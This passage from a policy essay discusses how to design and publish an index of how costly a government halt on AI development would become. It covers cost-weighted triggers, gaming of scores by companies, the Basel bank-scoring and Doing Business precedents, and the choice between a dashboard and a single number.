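A clock set by judgement can reflect things that no data series covers, such as a failed negotiation. But outsiders can't recalculate it or work out what would have moved it back. A move of nine minutes in a year also doesn't correspond to any measured quantity, so a reader can't tell whether the danger rose by a tenth or tripled. A clock would be an especially poor image for entrenchment, because it suggests that the point of no return is known and that movement towards it is normal.

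### A trigger from the costs of error

People who build recession rules usually try to avoid false alarms. Employ America's *Even if Sahm Rules Might Not Be Right This Time* points out that this leaves some risk of recession even when a rule has not gone off. A rule with no false alarms is appropriate only for someone who thinks a false alarm is much worse than a miss. Designers can set a better trigger by explicitly weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss.

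Suppose a government is considering a law that lets new computing contracts lapse without penalty if a halt comes. Let p be the probability that the government will need the law, meaning that within five years it will want a halt that it could not afford without the law. Let F be the loss from passing the law when it turns out to be unnecessary (a false alarm), and M the loss from failing to pass it when it is needed (a miss). Both losses are relative to making the right choice.

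- If the government acts, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F.
- If it doesn't act, its expected cost is p × M.

It should act when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F. Rearranging gives

p > F / (F + M)

Two officials might agree on all the data and still apply this rule differently. The figures are invented.

| | Official A | Official B |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a false alarm, F | $20 billion | $150 billion |
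| Cost of a miss, M | $380 billion | $350 billion |
| Act when p exceeds | 5% | 30% |
| Expected cost of acting if p = 12% | $17.6 billion | $132 billion |
| Expected cost of not acting if p = 12% | $45.6 billion | $42 billion |

At a probability of 12%, A passes the law and B does not. B expects the law to drive a lot of investment abroad, while A thinks lenders would adapt. Research could settle the factual part of their disagreement, but part may be about values, such as how bad it would be to lose control of AI.

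Turning these probabilities into index values also requires an assumption about how p changes with the index. Suppose p is 2% when the index is at 200 and rises by one percentage point for every 20 index points. Official A's trigger is then 260 and official B's is 760. No one can estimate this relationship yet, so the publisher of an entrenchment index has no good basis for announcing one official trigger.

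The trigger also depends on the action. A detailed plan for carrying out a halt might cost $10 million. If lacking one when it was needed would cost $10 billion, the plan is worth writing if the chance of needing it is above about 0.1%, a threshold so low that a government doesn't need an index to justify writing it.

### How readers may react

A high reading could persuade legislators to act before a halt gets even more expensive, or it could persuade them that they are too late. Their reaction probably depends on how the publisher presents the number. "Waiting another year would add $300 billion to the cost of a halt" gives them a reason to act now, while "Entrenchment has reached 87 out of 100" encourages people to give up, especially if they think 100 means a halt is impossible. A dollar figure or an index with no upper limit avoids that suggestion.

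Publication could also strengthen the feedback between lending and entrenchment, because investors who saw a high score would worry less about a halt. The Basel Committee describes a similar problem, in which banks that expect a government rescue take more risks. Important banks have to hold extra capital, which partly offsets the advantage of being too big to fail, but a published entrenchment score would give companies that kind of advantage without a capital requirement to offset it.

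### Companies that know they are being scored

The economist Charles Goodhart argued in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once officials use it for control. He was writing about monetary policy, but Goodhart's law now usually means that a measure becomes less reliable when people have a reason to influence it.

The Basel score provides unusually good evidence of this. A bank with $1 trillion of risk-weighted assets needs $10 billion of extra capital if it scores 229 and $15 billion if it scores 230. The ECB (2023) notes that such jumps give banks a motive to lower their scores. Most of the indicators describe a bank on the last day of its financial year, so it can lower its score by shrinking for a few weeks around that date and then growing back, a practice known as window dressing.

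Naylor, Corrias and Welz, in *Arbitraging the G-SIB framework*, tested for this with quarterly data on 70 large banks from 2010 to 2022. They compared banks that expected to be just below a boundary with banks above one or far from one, before and after the extra capital requirements began to take effect in 2016. The two groups had behaved alike before, but afterwards those just below a boundary cut their derivatives at year-end by significantly more. Across all the banks, the scoring system accounted for a reduction of about €30 trillion in the face value of derivatives, nearly half of the total year-end drop.

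A study of banks in the European Union found that some could shrink enough at year-end to avoid designation, according to its abstract on Mondo Visione, so some banks may have stayed off the list.

The Financial Services Forum, which represents the largest American banks, disputes the evidence in *GSIB Scores and Window Dressing*. It argues that tax planning and contract renewals also reduce activity at the end of a year. These factors could explain why most banks shrink at that time, but they don't easily explain why banks just below a boundary began to shrink more than the others once the requirements took effect.

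The Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks* (2024) proposed scoring banks on yearly averages, preferably of daily values. An entrenchment index could also average companies' figures wherever they publish more than one a year.

AI companies could have reasons to raise or lower their scores. A developer that wanted to appear indispensable to lenders or ministers might report a contract's maximum value rather than its minimum. In the earlier example of a $10 billion server contract that could grow to $30 billion, this would triple the reported commitment without the company buying anything. If a high score brought new regulation, the same company might report the minimum or delay signing until the next quarter.

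Some attempts to lower a score would be welcome. If a company replaced a firm contract with one that it could leave after 90 days, the index would fall because a halt would now cost less. Regulators hope that important banks will respond the same way. The publisher should therefore prefer indicators that a company can change only by changing what a halt would cost. Broad definitions also help. The credit gap counts borrowing from every kind of lender, so moving loans from banks to other lenders doesn't lower it. An AI index that counted both purchase commitments and leases would not fall if a company switched from one to the other.

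### When the publisher has something to gain

In 2003 the World Bank began publishing *Doing Business*, an annual report that measured business regulation and later ranked 190 economies on it. Governments competed to move up the ranking, and some set up teams to reform the rules it scored. The Bank paused publication in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data, and closed the series in September 2021.

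The trouble was partly inside the Bank, where an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale found that staff had changed data for several countries, including China and Saudi Arabia. A draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th, but the published version put it 78th, the same as the year before. The investigators said senior managers had pressed staff to find changes that would improve China's ranking at a time when the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, denied wrongdoing and kept her later job as head of the International Monetary Fund.

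*Doing Business* had a published method and collected its data from thousands of local lawyers and accountants, but these safeguards weren't enough because the institution that calculated the scores also depended on governments that cared about them. An entrenchment index would face the same risk if it relied on an AI developer for money or confidential data. A campaign group might be no safer as a publisher, since its donations could depend on the index rising.

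### One number or a dashboard

Some of these problems come from combining everything into one total. The alternative is a dashboard, a set of separate series published side by side. The European Union has used one, the macroeconomic imbalance scoreboard, since 2012 to look for economic trouble in its member countries. For most of that time it has had 14 main indicators, each with its own threshold. A country crosses a threshold if, for example, its government debt exceeds 60% of GDP or its unemployment rate averages more than 10% over three years.

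The European Commission based most of the thresholds on the highest or lowest quarter of past values, so they don't mark the point where an economy breaks down. Countries also cross them often. If each of 14 indicators had a one-in-four chance of crossing its threshold, independently of the others, a country would have less than a 2% chance of crossing none (0.75¹⁴ ≈ 0.018).

EU law therefore forbids the Commission from drawing conclusions mechanically from the scoreboard. Each year economists examine the figures along with other evidence, and the Commission chooses some countries for an in-depth review. The scoreboard is useful for choosing which countries to examine, but much less effective at making governments act. The Commission can eventually propose fines for countries that use the euro, but none had been imposed by 2025, and Germany's trade and income surplus stayed above the threshold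 for years without a penalty.

A dashboard needs no weights or common scale, and a fault in one series doesn't affect the others. For example, the break in the data when the Census Bureau changed its question about AI would have affected one line of a dashboard but the whole of a composite index.

The case for a single number is that people notice it. Few newspapers would report that three of eight series had risen, and when a dashboard shows the series separately, each side can quote whichever one supports its argument. To produce a total, the designer also has to state how much one loss counts against another, whereas readers of a dashboard make that judgement privately and perhaps inconsistently.

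For entrenchment, the arguments for the dashboard are stronger. A publisher could still give journalists a total for losses with a dollar value and keep everything else on separate lines. Thresholds on individual lines could prompt a review, as they do in the EU. For example, the publisher might review any company whose capital spending exceeds its operating cash flow. Alphabet would have met that threshold in the third quarter of 2026. The publisher would then examine how much of the gap came from a one-off fine and how much from borrowing for data centres.

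### Safeguards for publication

The publisher should fix the rules before seeing the data they will apply to. The rules should name the companies, the line in each filing, the treatment of conditional contracts and the method for filling gaps. The publisher will still need to update them as the industry changes, but should do so at set intervals. The Basel Committee, for example, reviews its method every three years. Whenever the rules change, the publisher should calculate at least one year under both versions, so that readers can separate the effect of the new method from real growth.

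Exceptions also need rules. Under the Basel system, a national regulator has to give a stronger justification for seeking a lower capital requirement for one of its own banks than for seeking a higher one. The publisher of an AI index could similarly demand more evidence for corrections that benefit the company requesting them.

Release dates should be public in advance. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) co-ordinates financial regulation among major economies. Its *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025) announced that the next list would come out in November 2026, and it did. A fixed date makes it harder to hold back an awkward figure until after a vote in Congress. For an entrenchment index, a sensible date would be a few weeks after the large technology companies file their quarterly accounts.

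Old versions of the index should stay available when the figures change. Anthropic's stated commitments, for example, changed within eight days in November 2026. Without a record of what was known on each date, nobody could fairly test whether the index had given a useful warning. The credit gap already partly follows this practice, because its trend for each quarter uses only data up to that quarter.

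Each release should also give a range of error, because rounding alone can move a reading across the trigger, as it could with the Sahm reading of July 2024. A government might wait for two high readings in a row before acting, which would prevent some false alarms but delay its response by three months whenever the first reading was right. The estimates of F and M should include that trade-off so that people can debate it.

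Finally, the index needs an independent custodian, such as a university or a statistical office, with secure funding that comes from neither AI companies nor campaigners. The custodian should publish the data and the code so that outsiders can repeat the calculation. The Basel Committee publishes the sample totals, the cut-offs and every bank's indicators, so anyone can check a bank's score.

The custodian should not decide what happens when the index reaches a trigger. For stimulus payments, Sahm suggested that Congress set the amount and prepare the systems before a recession, and that the trigger then prompt a vote on whether to send them. A legislature could do the same for contract law or plans for a halt, with the bill already drafted and a vote due within, say, 30 days of the reading.
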